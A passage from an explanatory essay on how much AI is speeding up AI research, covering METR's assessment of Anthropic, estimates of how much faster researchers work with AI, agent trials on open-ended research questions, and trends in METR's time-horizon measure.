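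Slow experiments have a similar effect. If a project takes ten weeks and researchers spend four of them waiting for a training run, AI that did all the other work instantly would make the project 2.5 times as fast, but even better AI could not shorten the four-week wait. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied similar reasoning to programming. If half of the work is something other than coding and cannot be replaced, faster coding can at most double the overall speed. A laboratory that produces many times more code may therefore be testing more ideas without finding good ones more often. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

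### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment between 12 August and 29 October. They studied Anthropic's internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

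METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

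Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to standard tests than its competitors'. The index therefore gives good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence that its pace doubled.

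The acceleration is clearer when the data include unreleased models, which only Anthropic and the people it gives access can test. Mowshowitz writes that, based on public models alone, one could argue for steady progress apart from a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model.

Anthropic was allowed to redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose when this happened. METR reports that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, so publishing it might not have given a clear answer.

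The public learned more because an outside reader saw the private version of Anthropic's risk report. In August, the public version had said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, and added that the factor might plausibly have passed 2 already. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

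Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company crosses that threshold once it expects the pace of progress to double, even if it has not yet observed a doubling. Based on the policy and METR's public assessment, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI labour

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, and Anthropic estimates that Claude led almost no research until after February 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change.

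Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculated how much faster the researchers must have become. Progress in AI comes from better software and more training compute. If only software progress speeds up, it has to more than double for total progress to double. If software normally supplies half of total progress, it must improve three times as fast (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). If it supplies two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for other causes, Cotra used a range of two to three times.

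She then assumed that labour and experimental computing matter equally, which gives labour an exponent of 0.5. Without extra computing, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in software, or about four- to ninefold. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she thinks the speed-up in labour today may be about tenfold, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in one.

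The amount of labour needed depends heavily on the assumed growth in computing. With Greenblatt's exponents, a two- to threefold speed-up in software progress requires 3.5 to 7.4 times as much labour if computing grows no faster than before. If computing for experiments rises in the same proportion as labour, two to three times as much of each is enough.

Tadepalli argues that something like this happened. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test gains more from each extra chip, so it has a strong incentive to buy more. He puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50% once the extra R&D compute is counted separately. If labour and computing grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, which is consistent with his estimate.

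In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure was almost six times Epoch AI's estimate of its quarterly average for 2025. Much of that computing served a far larger number of customers, so the increase does not show how much research computing grew. But the investors and customers who paid for bigger models were also paying for AI labour and for the experiments that made it useful. Research budgets may be no less important than before, even if AI has changed what they buy.

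Survey estimates of AI's effect on research workers vary widely. Cotra reports that Anthropic staff informally estimated that internal models made them about twelve times as fast. In a May 2026 survey of AI use (METR, 2026), participants thought that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. They put the gain at 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026, and expected it to be 2.5-fold in March 2027. METR saw tentative reasons to think these estimates were too high.

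METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that month and criticised the company's survey of its staff for its small sample and for counting one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic's figure of 26% does not rely on staff opinion, but the company's own models produced the ratings behind it. The figure also cannot keep growing at the same pace, since two more doublings would take it past 100%. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. A few months of very fast growth from near zero are a poor guide to how quickly AI will take over the hardest part of the work, though Todd's dates may prove right.

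Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This is the hyperbolic case in the table, and it requires AI labour to keep speeding up research even as easy ideas run out and experiments compete for chips. One doubling in the pace of progress could be the start of this compounding or a one-time gain from tools that write code well.

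### Research questions without a known answer

Companies have given models whole engineering projects in AI development. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the final stage of training a smaller model, Luna. According to The Decoder, Sol's instructions were fairly vague. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed both models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

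Open-ended research has proved harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, so that the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and separate credits for graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as if for a leading conference.

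The reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the human researchers' initial ideas, but dropped the most ambitious of them after small, weak experiments. One had planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Neither spent half of its $3,000 budget. Automated reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance over fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying a different approach.

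The agents handled the engineering well, searching the literature, repairing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Twelve of the study's co-authors had made predictions beforehand. Of the eleven who predicted whether the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix, nine expected that they would, which was too pessimistic. The median prediction of a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance was too high.

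Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were grading an AI's work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all of the same failures. They have not yet tested the strongest models of late 2026.

These results don't contradict METR's. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where a program can check the answer, and Kirgis and colleagues list several such tasks in AI research on which agents have beaten human experts, such as training a small language model as fast as possible. Kirgis and colleagues also raise, but don't answer, the question of how much progress at the leading laboratories comes from open-ended research and how much from improving a known score step by step. If most of it comes from improving known scores, AI could keep speeding up the field while remaining a poor judge of which questions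 to ask. AI's judgement may be improving too. In an experiment at Anthropic described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched human judgement about the next step in difficult research sessions 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

### Scientists in other fields

In other sciences, AI could save researchers a lot of time without speeding up their projects much. If a scientist could do a 40-hour week's work in 33 hours, the seven hours saved would allow about 21% more work, but this would be a one-time increase. To raise the growth rate permanently, the hours saved would have to keep increasing, and scientists would have to spend them on whatever is holding their research back. If AI helps them think of hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, the untested hypotheses pile up. Drug companies had a similar problem when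 sequencing became cheap but human trials remained expensive.

Agents that could also run the experiments would relieve part of this bottleneck, at least where the experiments are computer simulations. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tests agents on 15 unsolved problems from ten scientists in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Each scientist proposes a follow-up to an existing paper and lists in advance what a publishable answer must contain, so that others can grade the result consistently. The test's creators consider it challenging for current agents.

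### Longer tasks, and what they measure

The best-known trend in AI capability is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR records how long experts take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then tests a model on the same tasks. The model's horizon is the task length, measured in expert time, at which METR estimates that the model succeeds half of the time. A model with a one-hour horizon therefore fails about half of the tasks that take experts an hour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives the horizon for 80% success.

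From 2019 to 2025 the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The Next Web gives a horizon of about four minutes for Anthropic's best model in March 2024. Growth from four minutes to 40 hours over the 32 months to November 2026 is a 600-fold increase, or one doubling every three and a half months, which supports the 3.6-month estimate.

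A doubling time that halves within a few years could mean that growth is hyperbolic, or equally that one exponential trend replaced another, as happened several times in the count of scientific papers. The measurements have also become less certain as the tasks have grown longer. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

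Progress was uneven across kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models largely by rewarding correct answers, which is easier in coding and mathematics than in choosing a research direction.

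The shape of a capability curve also depends on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius are for temperature. On Epoch AI's index, the best models have improved in a straight line since September 2024, while on METR's they have improved exponentially over much the same period. Neither result is wrong, because the logarithm of METR's time horizon would also rise in a roughly straight line, and nobody knows which scale better reflects how much the models have improved. The same doubt applies to the finding that Anthropic's progress doubled, since it assumes that a point on the index means as much in 2026 as in 2024.

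Even a perfect scale of AI capability would not measure how much new knowledge AI produces. When a model finishes a week-long task that METR's experts have already completed, its time horizon rises, but nobody learns anything new about the task's subject. A discovery may take only an afternoon of work and leave the horizon unchanged. Longer horizons mean that AI can do more research work, but the knowledge gained depends on which questions people give it and whether anyone tests the answers.
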